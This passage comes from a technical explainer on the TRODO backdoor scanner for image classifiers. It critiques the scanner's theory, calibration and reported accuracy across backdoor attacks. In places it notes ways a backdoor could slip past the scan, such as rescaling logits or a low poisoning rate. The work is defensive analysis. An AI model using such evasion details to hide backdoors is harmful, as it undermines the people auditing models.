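Here ℓ is the number of poisoned examples, a is √2 − 1, and b is a term that shrinks as the classifier separates the clean classes more widely. They conclude that the perturbation is very similar to the trigger, but the bound guarantees less than that. Even with unlimited poisoned data, the right-hand side never exceeds 0.38, so the angle between the perturbation and the trigger could still be 67.5 degrees. A ratio of 0.38 would still be a strong alignment, because a random direction in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image would typically have a ratio of only about 0.02.

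All this evidence comes from perturbing ID images to cause a mistake, whereas the scanner perturbs distorted images to raise the ID-score. This matters because the ID-score is the probability of the model's top class. Suppose the model gives "yield" a slightly higher probability than any other class for a distorted stop sign, and the backdoor's target is "speed limit". To raise the ID-score, PGD increases the "yield" logit relative to the others, including "speed limit". This will tend to move the image away from the trigger, unless "speed limit" becomes the top class along the way. The mechanism would work better if backdoored models already tended to favour the target class for unfamiliar images. This seems plausible, but the results for ID images don't establish it.

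### Why adversarial training may not hide the effect

An attacker could try to remove the signature by adversarially training the model on the poisoned data. Mirzaei and colleagues argue that this won't work because adversarial training protects ID images but leaves OOD images vulnerable.

Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) illustrate the idea in *HALO* with points on a plane. Two square regions contain the familiar classes and two others contain outliers. They trained a small network to classify the familiar points and to be unsure about the outliers. When they adversarially trained it on only the familiar points, it classified them all correctly under any allowed perturbation, but perturbations could still push some outliers across the boundary and make the network confident about them. Adversarial training on only the outliers produced the opposite weakness, and only adversarial training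 on both removed both weaknesses.

Real images show a similar pattern. According to *Better the Devil you Know* (2019), attacks on OOD images were up to four times as successful as attacks on ID images when the target was an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. For networks without adversarial training, the success rates were almost identical.

Mirzaei and colleagues support their argument with figures from *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022). The figures are average AUCs for using the maximum softmax probability to separate CIFAR-10 from eight OOD datasets. An attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range.

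| Classifier | AUC, no attack | AUC, attack on OOD images | AUC, attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, no adversarial training | 0.975 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| Adversarial training | 0.735 | 0.442 | 0.174 |
| Helper-based adversarial training | 0.770 | 0.548 | 0.325 |

Mirzaei and colleagues reproduce only the first and last columns of figures. In the last column, the attacker makes OOD images look familiar and ID images look unfamiliar. The scanner never perturbs ID images, so the middle column is the relevant one. There, the AUC of the adversarially trained classifier falls from 0.735 to 0.442, about half the drop in the last column. An AUC of 0.442 is still worse than chance, but adversarial training clearly leaves OOD images less exposed than they were without it.

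An independent measurement by Lyons Keenan and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They tested a classifier trained with TRADES, a common form of adversarial training. When they attacked the OOD images, its AUC fell from 0.717 to 0.586 for CIFAR-100 and from 0.801 to 0.673 for photographs of house numbers, which are much less like CIFAR-10. The two drops are almost equal, so this result doesn't support Mirzaei and colleagues' view that near-OOD images are especially vulnerable in adversarially trained models.

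The budgets also differ. A change of 8/255 to every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of 1.7, about 36 times the scanner's budget. However, Mirzaei and colleagues adversarially trained their test models with a budget of only 2/255, which should give less protection than the 8/255 used in the other studies.

More importantly, none of these classifiers had a backdoor, so the results explain why an adversarially trained model can still have a signature well above zero, but not why the signature would be larger in a backdoored model.

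### Theorem 1: moving away from the training data

Mirzaei and colleagues offer two theorems in support of their argument. Both concern adversarial risk, the average amount by which the best small perturbation can raise a model's output. For a model h with weights w, images x from a distribution P, and perturbations δ no longer than α, it is

R(P) = E[max h(w, x + δ) − h(w, x)] ≈ α · E‖∇ₓh(w, x)‖

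The approximation holds for small α. A model has a high adversarial risk if its output has a steep slope at a typical image.

To represent near-OOD images, the theorem alters the distribution's moments. A moment of order k is the average of a product of k pixel values, so the moments of order 1 are the mean pixel values. The altered distribution P′ has every moment of order k raised by s, with the moments of all other orders unchanged. Theorem 1 gives the bound

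R(P′) ≥ α|s| · M − α‖E[∇ₓh(w, x)]‖

The average on the right is over the original distribution. M depends on the model's derivatives of order k + 1, so for k = 1 it measures how quickly the slope changes from one image to another.

The simplest example is an image with one pixel, x, and a model h(x) = x², which has a slope of 2x. If the mean pixel value is μ and the defender adds s to every pixel value, the average steepness is at least 2|s| − 2|μ|, so a large shift moves the image to a steeper part of the curve.

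The theorem doesn't involve a trigger and applies equally to clean models. To help the scanner, it would have to show that M is larger in a backdoored model, but it doesn't address this. The bound also grows with |s|, so it is higher for images further from the training data, which gives no reason to prefer near-OOD images.

The altered distribution is also a problem, because a pixel's mean can't keep rising while its mean square stays the same. If pixels have a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, it is impossible to shift only the moments of order k, because the moments of all other orders already determine each pixel's distribution (by the Müntz–Szász theorem). Theorem 1 is therefore at best an analogy for real images.

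### Theorem 2: more poison and larger triggers

Theorem 2 does compare different amounts of poison. The training data consists of n clean images, whose labels are a linear function of their pixels, and m poisoned images. Each poisoned image is a clean one plus the trigger t, with the attacker's target value y_c as its label. The model is linear, or a two-layer network that Mirzaei and colleagues approximate as linear in its weights, and least squares determines the weights. As n grows, they conclude that

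R(P) = Ω((m/n) · ‖t‖)

The symbol Ω means "at least proportional to, once the quantity is large enough", so adversarial risk grows at least in proportion to the poisoning ratio times the size of the trigger.

A model with two inputs is enough to test this. Let s now stand for a signal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the clean label equal s. Let u be the coordinate in which the trigger appears, independent of s, with mean 0 and variance v in clean images. The attacker adds t to u and sets the label to c. For every clean image there are r = m/n poisoned ones. The model predicts as + bu, and least squares chooses a and b to minimise

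E[(as + bu − s)²] + r · E[(as + b(u + t) − c)²]

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives (1 + r)a = 1. The derivative with respect to b gives (v(1 + r) + rt²)b = rtc. The weights are therefore

a = 1 / (1 + r)

b = rtc / (v(1 + r) + rt²)

The trigger weight b has t in the numerator but t² in the denominator, so it can't keep growing with t. The table shows the result for r = 0.1 and v = c = 1. The last column is the length of the weight vector, which equals the adversarial risk divided by α.

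| Trigger size t | Trigger weight b | Effect of the whole trigger, bt | √(a² + b²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.913 |
| 3 | 0.150 | 0.450 | 0.921 |
| 10 | 0.090 | 0.901 | 0.914 |

The trigger weight rises and then falls, peaking at t = √11, or about 3.3. The backdoor keeps getting stronger, because the effect of the whole trigger approaches the target value of 1. But a larger trigger is a larger input, so it needs less weight per unit, and a small perturbation becomes more effective only when the weight rises. The clean model has a signal weight of 1 and a trigger weight of 0, so its adversarial risk is higher than that of any backdoored model in the table. Poisoned labels are unrelated to the signal, so they reduce the signal weight by more than the trigger weight makes up for.

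The mistake is in how the proof handles an inverse matrix. The least-squares solution is the inverse of a matrix of second moments multiplied by a vector. In the example, the inverse has the diagonal entries 1/(1 + r) and 1/(v(1 + r) + rt²), and the vector has the entries 1 and rtc. Mirzaei and colleagues correctly note that the vector grows with rt, but then state that the size of the inverse is Ω(1), a bound that doesn't depend on t. The inverse does keep its size in the direction of the signal. But it shrinks roughly as 1/(rt²) in the direction of the trigger, which is where the vector grows, so multiplying the two sizes is invalid. The proof for the two-layer network contains the same mistake.

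The theorem's intuition holds in some cases. For a small trigger, rt² is negligible and b is almost proportional to rt. The result also depends on v, which measures how much clean images vary in the direction of the trigger. An attacker would want a pattern that hardly ever occurs naturally, so v would be small. With v = 0.01, t = 1 and r = 0.1, the trigger weight is 0.90 and the length of the weight vector is 1.28, compared with 1 for the clean model, so the backdoor does make the model more sensitive. As v approaches 0, b approaches c/t, so a smaller trigger makes the model more sensitive and the amount of poison no longer affects b.

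Even a corrected theorem would not cover OOD images, because its adversarial risk is an average over the training distribution. A linear model also can't show any difference between ID and OOD images, because its slope is the same everywhere. Mirzaei and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only noiseless data and networks of up to two layers.

### Detection at different poisoning rates

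Mirzaei and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate in real networks. They expected a higher rate to enlarge the blind spots and make the backdoor easier to detect. The table shows the scanner's accuracy in per cent for all-to-one attacks, averaged over five datasets. "Standard" and "adversarial" refer to how they trained the scanned models.

| Poisoning rate | With training images, standard | With training images, adversarial | Without training images, standard | Without training images, adversarial |
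|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88.8 | 85.1 | 78.3 | 75.9 |
| 3% | 90.4 | 87.0 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
| 5% | 91.6 | 88.3 | 81.3 | 78.5 |
| 10% | 90.7 | 87.3 | 79.4 | 77.0 |

Ten times as much poison improves accuracy by at most about two percentage points, and accuracy is lower at 10% than at 5% in every column. The drop is small (0.9 points in the first column, while repeated runs at 10% varied by about 1.4 points), but it also appears in each of the five datasets separately, so it may not be pure chance.

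This doesn't look like steady growth with the poisoning rate, but accuracy is an indirect test because a signature can keep growing past the threshold without affecting accuracy. The linear example suggests another explanation, that more poisoned examples have little effect once the model has learned the trigger. With v = 0.01 and t = 1, a tenfold increase in r, from 0.01 to 0.1, less than doubles the trigger weight, from 0.50 to 0.90.

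The flat curve helps defenders. If the signature were proportional to the amount of poison, an attacker could escape detection by poisoning 1% of the images instead of 10%.

### Clean models have weak points too

However, small perturbations can also make a clean model confident about OOD images. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) reports that several standard OOD detectors fail drastically under very small perturbations, even without a backdoor. In an extreme example, Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outlier exposure, and it separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUC of 0.906. When they perturbed the CIFAR-100 images, the AUC fell to 0.002, meaning the model almost always scored a perturbed CIFAR-100 image as more in-distribution than a real CIFAR-10 image.

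Clean models can have something like a trigger. *DeBackdoor* (2025), which describes a scanner that searches for triggers, attributes some of the scanner's false alarms to "natural" backdoors. In a digit classifier, for example, small changes can give many other digits the features of an 8, so the class 8 looks like a backdoor target even though nobody has tampered with the model.

The scanner can work even if clean models have blind spots, as long as the ID-score rises more in backdoored models. Whether it does depends on the budget. With a large budget, the ID-score might rise from 0.1 to 0.98 in a clean model and to 0.99 in a backdoored one, which is too close to tell the models apart. With a smaller budget, it might rise to 0.3 in the clean model and 0.6 in the backdoored one. Mirzaei and colleagues therefore calibrate the budget on a clean surrogate classifier.

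The reply is sound, but it implies that backdoored and clean models differ only in the size of the signature. That size also varies among clean models with their classes, architecture and training, so a backdoor stands out only if it adds more than this ordinary variation. A clean digit classifier with a natural bias toward predicting 8 could have a larger signature than a backdoored traffic-sign model, so the scanner needs to compare each model with clean ones that have similar classes, architecture and training.

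## How does a scan work, step by step?

Before scanning with TRODO, a defender chooses two numbers, the perturbation budget ε and the decision threshold τ. Both come from a surrogate classifier, a model that the defender knows is clean and that has the same architecture as the suspect. Every scan then runs the same way, whatever kind of trigger the attacker may have used.

### From distorted images to a signature

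The defender distorts n source images with the generator G to make the proxy OOD samples x₁ to xₙ. The suspect model classifies each sample x, and the defender records its ID-score, s(x). Starting from x, ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) then raise this score:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇s(xₜ)))

Here α is the step size. If a step takes the image to a point z whose distance from x is greater than ε, the projection Π pulls it back along a straight line:

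Π(z) = x + ε · (z − x) / ‖z − x‖

The result after ten steps is the perturbed sample x*. The signature is the average rise over all n samples:

S = (1/n) · Σ [s(xᵢ*) − s(xᵢ)]

If the signature is above the threshold, the scanner labels the model as backdoored.

The defender doesn't have to guess a target class, because each gradient is computed for whichever class currently has the highest probability. Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for every class, but this procedure needs ten gradient calculations per image regardless of the number of classes.

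Mirzaei and colleagues chose the maximum softmax probability as the ID-score partly because it always lies between 0 and 1. Some other measures of familiarity, such as the distance to the nearest training images, have no fixed upper limit.

### TRODO and TRODO-Zero

The scanner has two variants, which use different source images. The first, also called TRODO, distorts clean images from the suspect model's training distribution. Mirzaei and colleagues say only that a small set is enough. The second, TRODO-Zero, is for defenders who have no such images and distorts photographs from Tiny ImageNet instead.

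By default, TRODO-Zero uses 1% of what the paper describes as the Tiny ImageNet validation set, with 200 classes and 500 images per class, which would be 1,000 images. However, the standard Tiny ImageNet has 500 images per class in its training set and only 50 in its validation set, so the true number could be 100.

Even TRODO-Zero needs a dataset and a clean surrogate model. "Zero" means only that it uses no images from the suspect classifier's training distribution. Both variants normally use Tiny ImageNet for calibration.

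The paper doesn't always distinguish the variants clearly. It uses the symbol D_v for both the optional training images and the calibration dataset. It also has a table comparing several calibration datasets, and according to its caption, each one also supplies the OOD samples, as in TRODO-Zero. But the table's accuracies for Tiny ImageNet are those of TRODO, which are higher than TRODO-Zero's.

### Choosing the perturbation budget

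The perturbation budget must be large enough to reveal a blind spot but small enough that clean models don't become confident too. Mirzaei and colleagues choose the smallest budget that raises the surrogate's mean ID-score on distorted images to 0.5. They call this target the boundary confidence level, γ, because they take a score of 0.5 to mean that an image is near the model's decision boundary.

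This value has some logic to it. Two classes have the same probability on the boundary between them, so neither can exceed 0.5, and an image with a higher ID-score can't be on a boundary. But an image with a lower score isn't necessarily close to a boundary, and with ten classes, an image on a boundary could have an ID-score only slightly above 0.1.

To find the smallest perturbation, they use DeepFool, a 2016 method by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that looks for the smallest change that makes a classifier switch classes. It treats the network as if it were linear near the image, calculates the shortest route to the boundary, and repeats the calculation from the new point. For the ID-score, the same approximation gives

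length of the change ≈ (γ − s(x)) / ‖∇s(x)‖

Suppose a distorted image has an ID-score of 0.1 and the gradient has a length of 8.3. Raising the score by 0.4, to 0.5, then takes a change of length 0.4 / 8.3, or about 0.048. This happens to be close to the published budget of 0.0483 for ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network.

The published formula is harder to follow than the idea behind it. It defines δ as the smallest single perturbation that, when added to every image, raises the mean ID-score to γ, but DeepFool computes a separate perturbation for each image. The formula also returns the perturbation itself, while the scan needs only its length.

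A defender could avoid the problem by calibrating with PGD directly. If a trial budget of 0.02 raises the surrogate's mean ID-score to 0.25 and a budget of 0.08 raises it to 0.7, the right budget lies in between, and a few more trials will find it. Calibration would then also use the same method as the scan. PGD with sign steps is usually less efficient than following the exact gradient, so a budget from DeepFool may leave the surrogate's mean ID-score below 0.5 in an actual scan.

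### Setting the threshold

The threshold depends on how much the rise in ID-score varies in the surrogate. Mirzaei and colleagues take N = 50 of the surrogate's scores and convert each rise Sᵢ to

−log(1 − Sᵢ)

This stretches the upper end of the scale. A rise of 0.5 becomes 0.69, a rise of 0.9 becomes 2.30, and a rise of 0.99 becomes 4.61. They then fit a normal distribution (truncated, according to one passage) to the converted scores and look for a threshold that all 50 would stay below with a probability of 95%. If F is the fitted cumulative distribution and the scores are independent,

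F(τ)⁵⁰ = 0.95, so F(τ) = 0.95^(1/50) ≈ 0.99897

Each score therefore has only about a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold. For an ordinary normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this gives

τ ≈ μ + 3.08σ

For example, if the converted scores had a mean of 0.51 and a standard deviation of 0.21, the threshold would be 1.16. The published value for ResNet-18 is 1.1523. To convert it back into a rise in ID-score, the defender solves −log(1 − S) = 1.1523:

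S = 1 − exp(−1.1523) ≈ 0.68

This assumes a natural logarithm, as is usual. With base 10, the threshold would be a rise of 0.93, which no ten-class model could reach because its ID-score always starts at 0.1 or higher.

A mean rise of 0.68 is a demanding requirement. Suppose all ten logits of a model start equal and the perturbation raises one of them by d. The ID-score is then exp(d) / (exp(d) + 9), which rises from 0.1 to 0.5 at d = 2.20 and to 0.78 at d = 3.49. If the surrogate reaches 0.5, a perturbation with the same budget must raise the suspect's logit about 1.6 times as much to trigger an alarm.

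In the signature formula, the index i counts images, so the fit appears to describe how much the rise varies from image to image in one surrogate. The 95% therefore doesn't guarantee that the scanner will flag only 5% of clean models. An average over hundreds of images varies much less than a single image, which should make false alarms rarer than 5%. But differences between clean models, which can't be measured from a single surrogate, could make false alarms more common. To estimate the false-positive rate, the defender would have to scan many clean models and count the alarms.

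### A worked example

Suppose a defender has two ten-class ResNet-18 models, one clean and one backdoored. The table gives invented ID-scores for five proxy OOD samples, before and after the perturbation. A real scan would use many more samples.

| Sample | Clean, before | Clean, after | Rise | Backdoored, before | Backdoored, after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
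| 2 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Mean | 0.144 | 0.520 | 0.376 | 0.160 | 0.870 | 0.710 |

The clean model's signature of 0.376 converts to −log(0.624), or 0.47, well below the threshold of 1.1523. The backdoored model's signature of 0.710 converts to −log(0.290), or 1.24, which exceeds the threshold, so the scanner flags that model.

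The defender needs the average because the increases for individual samples overlap between the clean and backdoored models. Sample 4 rises by 0.50 in the clean model, and sample 3 rises by the same amount in the backdoored one.

Before the perturbation, the two models have nearly the same mean ID-score (0.144 and 0.160), so a defender who checked only their confidence on the distorted images would have little reason to suspect either.

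### A threshold that the signature can't reach

The pseudocode leaves out the conversion. It compares the mean rise directly with τ and returns "clean" if the rise is smaller. Since the ID-score can't rise by more than 1, a ResNet-18 model could never reach a threshold of 1.1523, and the scanner would label every such model clean. The published threshold for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, is 0.9150. A model would need at least 12 classes to reach that, and its ID-score would have to rise almost from the minimum to the maximum.

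Mirzaei and colleagues can't have run the pseudocode as written, because a scanner that never flags a ResNet-18 model would score 50% on their balanced test sets, far below the accuracy they report. The obvious correction is to convert the signature before the comparison, as in the worked example, but the two ways to convert it can give different results.

Suppose half the samples rise by 0.2 and the other half by 0.9. The mean rise is 0.55, which converts to 0.80, so the model passes. If the defender converts each rise before averaging, the values are 0.22 and 2.30, which average 1.26, and the scanner flags the model. The second method gives more weight to samples the model becomes almost certain about, and it never produces a lower result than the first. The threshold corresponds to a mean rise of 0.68 only with the first method.

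### Two readings of the budget

The paper gives a perturbation budget of 0.0483 for ResNet-18 but describes two ways of measuring the perturbation. The scan's definition limits the Euclidean length of the whole change (the L2 norm), while an appendix describes PGD with a limit on the change to each individual value (the L-infinity norm).

The difference is large. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and a change of equal size to each of them has a Euclidean length of √3072, or about 55, times that size. Assuming that pixel values run from 0 to 1, the two readings compare as follows:

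| | L2 limit | L-infinity limit |
|---|---|---|
| Change per value, spread evenly | 0.00087 | 0.0483 |
| In steps of an ordinary 8-bit image | 0.22 | 12.3 |
| Greatest Euclidean length | 0.0483 | 2.68 |

Under the L2 limit, a perturbation spread evenly across the image changes each pixel value by less than a quarter of the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. The scan can still use it because the network accepts fractional values, but saving the perturbed image as a normal file would lose most of the change.

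The main definition should carry more weight than the appendix, because the appendix describes PGD in general terms rather than specifying the scanner. The calibration also minimises an L2 norm. A limit of 12.3 steps per value seems too large for a budget that should only just raise a clean model's mean ID-score to 0.5. With a limit of 8 steps, the attacks by Azizmalayeri and colleagues were enough to make a vision transformer without adversarial training usually more confident about OOD images than about CIFAR-10 images.

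However, the update formula uses the sign of the gradient, as PGD typically does with an L-infinity limit. With an L2 limit, PGD usually divides the gradient by its length instead. Combining sign steps with an L2 limit is possible but awkward. For a 32 by 32 image, any step size above 0.00087 would exceed the limit in the first step. If the step size were much larger than that, then after projection each new step would almost replace the previous ones, and ten steps would achieve little more than one. Mirzaei and colleagues don't give the step size.

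The choice of norm also affects the explanation of why the scan works. With the L2 limit, the perturbation is tiny compared with a sticker trigger, which might have a Euclidean length of 3.5. With the L-infinity limit, the perturbation's Euclidean length could be 2.68, not much less than the sticker's, if it spread across the whole image. It would then change each value by about six times the 2/255 used for adversarial training, while an evenly spread L2 perturbation would change each value by only about a ninth of 2/255.

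Mirzaei and colleagues supplied code and a notebook with the conference version, so anyone reproducing their figures should take the norm, step size and conversion from there. A defender who starts from scratch can choose either norm but shouldn't reuse the published numbers, because the budget and threshold must come from the same procedure as the scan.

### When the ID-score starts too high

The calibration assumes that a clean model's ID-scores for OOD images start near the minimum, 1/K for K classes. But experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues showed that real networks can assign very high confidence to unfamiliar images.

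A high starting ID-score limits the signature, because the average rise can't exceed 1 minus the average starting score. With the ResNet-18 threshold, a model whose average starting score is above 0.32 will always pass, even if it has a backdoor.

A model with very large blind spots might treat many distorted images as ID before the defender perturbs them. If its mean ID-score rose from 0.60 to 0.99, the signature would be 0.39, almost the same as that of the clean model in the worked example. The defender should therefore compare both the starting scores and the signature with those of clean models.

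Measuring the rise in log-odds, log(s / (1 − s)), would be one way to avoid the ceiling on scores. On this scale, the rise from 0.60 to 0.99 is 4.2, whereas the clean model's rise from 0.144 to 0.520 is 1.9. Mirzaei and colleagues don't test this alternative, and it might make the result depend too much on a few samples with scores very close to 1.

If the surrogate is overconfident, the perturbation budget may be too small to reveal a backdoor. For example, if the surrogate's mean ID-score for distorted images is already 0.45, a tiny perturbation is enough to raise it to 0.5. If the mean starts above 0.5, the smallest sufficient perturbation is zero and the calibration fails.

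The scale of the logits also affects the ID-score. Some developers divide all of a model's logits by a constant to make its confidence match its accuracy, which doesn't change any classification. For example, if a ten-class model starts with equal logits and a perturbation raises one of them by 3.49, the ID-score reaches 0.78, which just meets the threshold. If the developer halves all the logits, the same perturbation raises that logit by only 1.74 and the ID-score reaches only 0.39, so the model would pass the scan even though its backdoor would work exactly as before.

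### Sensitivity to the 0.5 setting

In theory, a moderate boundary confidence level should work best, because a very low level makes the budget so small that ID-scores hardly rise in any model, while a very high level makes them rise steeply even in clean models. At a level of 0.8, a clean ten-class model should already have a signature of about 0.7, and the highest signature any ten-class model can have is 0.9.

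Mirzaei and colleagues tested seven levels on five datasets, including PubFig, which contains photographs of public figures. The table gives the scanner's accuracy in per cent, with averages calculated from their figures.

| Level γ | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | CIFAR-100 | PubFig | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 81.0 | 88.0 | 94.0 | 77.1 | 78.7 | 83.8 |
| 0.3 | 74.8 | 79.7 | 91.3 | 82.7 | 82.5 | 82.2 |
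| 0.4 | 89.1 | 85.6 | 92.6 | 80.2 | 84.4 | 86.4 |
| 0.5 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 96.6 | 86.7 | 88.1 | 90.7 |
| 0.6 | 85.2 | 81.0 | 90.1 | 84.2 | 90.3 | 86.2 |
| 0.7 | 75.6 | 87.5 | 88.6 | 84.3 | 86.2 | 84.4 |
| 0.8 | 81.8 | 77.4 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 81.6 |

A level of 0.5 gives the best average accuracy and the best accuracy on every dataset except PubFig, where 0.6 is better. As the level increases, accuracy rises and then falls smoothly only on PubFig. On MNIST, it jumps from 74.8% at 0.3 to 89.1% at 0.4. On CIFAR-10, it falls to 81.0% at 0.6, recovers to 87.5% at 0.7 and falls again to 77.4% at 0.8.

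A likely explanation for this is that many models have signatures so close to the threshold that a slightly different budget or threshold changes their labels. Variation between runs seems too small to explain it. Over ten runs at the default level, the reported variation is 0.1 for MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10.

They write that they changed only the level, but they must also have refitted the threshold. If the threshold had stayed at a rise of 0.68, a level of 0.8 would have made the scanner flag most clean ten-class models, and accuracy would have been close to 50%. An unstable threshold fit may therefore partly explain the uneven results.

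The accuracies at 0.5 are identical to the scanner's main results, which suggests that the researchers compared the levels on the same models they used to evaluate the scanner. They have an independent reason for choosing 0.5, but a defender with different models can't assume it is the best level for those models, and a poor choice could lower accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

### Calibrating for each architecture

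Architectures differ in how strongly their outputs respond to small changes in the input. If the gradient is half as long, it takes about twice the perturbation to produce the same rise in ID-score. Mirzaei and colleagues therefore calibrate each architecture separately. These are their settings with Tiny ImageNet, with the threshold also converted into a mean rise:

| Architecture | Budget ε | Threshold τ | Mean rise at threshold |
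|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.0483 | 1.1523 | 0.68 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | 0.0527 | 1.0179 | 0.64 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.0609 | 0.9150 | 0.60 |

PreAct ResNet-18 differs from ResNet-18 mainly in the order of some operations, but even this changes both settings. The vision transformer needs a budget 26% larger than ResNet-18 does. If a defender scanned it with the ResNet-18 settings, the perturbation would be too weak and the threshold too high, so the scan would tend to miss backdoors. Scanning a ResNet-18 model with the transformer's settings would tend to cause false alarms.

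The calibration dataset makes much less difference. For ResNet-18, the budget is between 0.0476 and 0.0491 whether the dataset contains clothing, house numbers or everyday photographs.

The similar budgets are surprising because Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes and the other three datasets have ten. The paper's description of the method's limitations implies that each surrogate was trained on its calibration dataset. If all logits start out equal, reaching an ID-score of 0.5 requires raising one of them by log(199), or 5.29, with 200 classes, but only by log(9), or 2.20, with ten. If the surrogates were equally sensitive, the Tiny ImageNet one should therefore need about 2.4 times the budget of the others. The similar budgets suggest either that the 200-class network is correspondingly more sensitive or that the surrogates weren't trained as the description implies.

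A scan could raise false alarms if the surrogate and the suspect model have different numbers of classes. Suppose a budget raises one logit by 5.29 in a 200-class surrogate. In a clean ten-class model with equal sensitivity, the same budget would raise the ID-score from 0.1 to 0.96, well past the threshold. It would be safer to train the surrogate with the same number of classes and image size as the suspect model.

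Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes, which is another reason to match the surrogate to the suspect. The published settings are the same for standard and adversarially trained models. A defender who doesn't know how the developer trained the suspect could prepare a surrogate of each kind and scan with both settings. This would take more training and might produce more false alarms.

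Mirzaei and colleagues acknowledge that calibration can be time-consuming for a new architecture. A company that checks many copies of one standard network calibrates only once. A public repository with hundreds of custom designs would need a clean surrogate for each, and training these surrogates could take far longer than the scans.

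## How accurate is the scan, and does it hold up against a prepared attacker?

In their own tests, Mirzaei and colleagues found that TRODO labels about nine in ten models correctly. A later paper with the same first author reports accuracy closer to eight in ten, and it is about six in ten on the hardest set of public test models. No independent group appears to have published a test of TRODO.

### The benchmark and the main results

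The benchmark combines five datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, German traffic signs and PubFig) with two label mappings. Each combination has a balanced set of 320 models, with backdoors from eight attacks. Mirzaei and colleagues also repeated this with adversarial training, for a total of 3,200 backdoored ResNet-18 models.

The table shows average accuracy over the five datasets in per cent, next to the best of nine rival scanners.

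| Label mapping | Training of the scanned models | TRODO | Best rival | Rival's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | Standard | 90.7 | MM-BD | 79.3 |
| All-to-one | Adversarial | 87.3 | FreeEagle | 72.3 |
| All-to-all | Standard | 87.5 | UMD | 76.1 |
| All-to-all | Adversarial | 86.1 | UMD | 57.7 |

MM-BD checks whether some input can make the network favour one class by an unusually wide margin. FreeEagle searches the network's internal representations for a class with an abnormally high probability. UMD reconstructs a trigger for each pair of classes and tests whether it also works on other pairs.

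With standard training, TRODO leads the best rival scanner by 11.4 percentage points in both the all-to-one and all-to-all tests. With adversarially trained models, it leads by 15.0 points in the all-to-one test and 28.4 in the all-to-all test. Mirzaei and colleagues claim a lead of 24.8 points for these models. That matches TRODO's all-to-one lead over ABS, a scanner that stimulates individual neurons, but FreeEagle beat ABS in that test by almost ten points.

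Adversarial training lowers TRODO's accuracy by 1.4 to 3.4 points, compared with 17.2 points for MM-BD in the all-to-one test and 18.4 for UMD in the all-to-all test. This is good evidence that adversarial training doesn't hide the signature, although the test models had only mild adversarial training.

TRODO was more accurate than MM-BD on average, but MM-BD did better on CIFAR-100 (88.5% against 86.7%). MM-BD also needs no clean images, whereas TRODO distorts images from the training distribution. TRODO-Zero, which doesn't use images from that distribution, averaged 79.4% in the all-to-one test, practically the same as MM-BD.

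### Results by attack and architecture

This table gives the scan's accuracy for each attack in per cent, because an average over all eight attacks can hide a trigger that the scan usually misses. The tests used equal numbers of clean and backdoored ResNet-18 models. The last column is the average of the other five.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | CIFAR-100 | PubFig | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
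| BPP | 99.7 | 96.0 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Blended | 100.0 | 97.0 | 75.8 | 95.0 | 95.7 | 92.7 |
| BadNet | 99.7 | 93.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 | 87.2 | 90.2 |
| WaNet | 83.5 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 82.2 | 85.4 | 90.2 |
| Input-aware | 93.0 | 92.3 | 99.2 | 82.9 | 83.4 | 90.2 |
| Color | 87.8 | 89.7 | 91.1 | 95.2 | 80.4 | 88.8 |
| SIG | 99.0 | 78.8 | 89.1 | 80.6 | 82.3 | 86.0 |
| SSBA | 68.1 | 80.5 | 86.2 | 88.6 | 90.4 | 82.8 |

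Each attack has 20 backdoored models per dataset, so a balanced comparison has 40 models, and misclassifying one lowers accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. Many of the smaller differences could therefore be due to chance. The larger ones don't follow a simple pattern. The scan caught every warping backdoor (WaNet) on CIFAR-10 but did much worse on CIFAR-100, and blended triggers were the easiest to find on MNIST and the hardest on traffic signs.

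The scan's 68.1% accuracy on SSBA for MNIST overstates how well it detects that attack. The scan scored 100% on Blended for the same dataset, so it raised no false alarms on the clean models in that comparison. If the SSBA test used the same clean models, all its errors were missed backdoors, and the scan caught only 36% of the SSBA models. By the same reasoning, it caught about 58% of the SIG models on CIFAR-10.

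Some of these misses may have happened because the attack itself worked poorly. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) tried two other attacks on MNIST in *SoK*, a study of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences. The triggers rarely worked, so they considered it reasonable that scanners found little. Mirzaei and colleagues report their models' accuracy on clean images but not how often each trigger works, so readers can't tell a well-hidden backdoor from a weak one.

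Accuracy also depends on the architecture. On PreAct ResNet-18 models, TRODO averaged 88.5% for all-to-one attacks and 86.9% for all-to-all attacks, close to its results on ResNet-18. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, it averaged 82.8% and 81.9%. Rival methods also lost accuracy on transformers, and TRODO's lead over the best of them grew to more than 14 points. However, the transformer tests used only five backdoored models for each attack and dataset, compared with 20 for the other two architectures.

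### The TrojAI models

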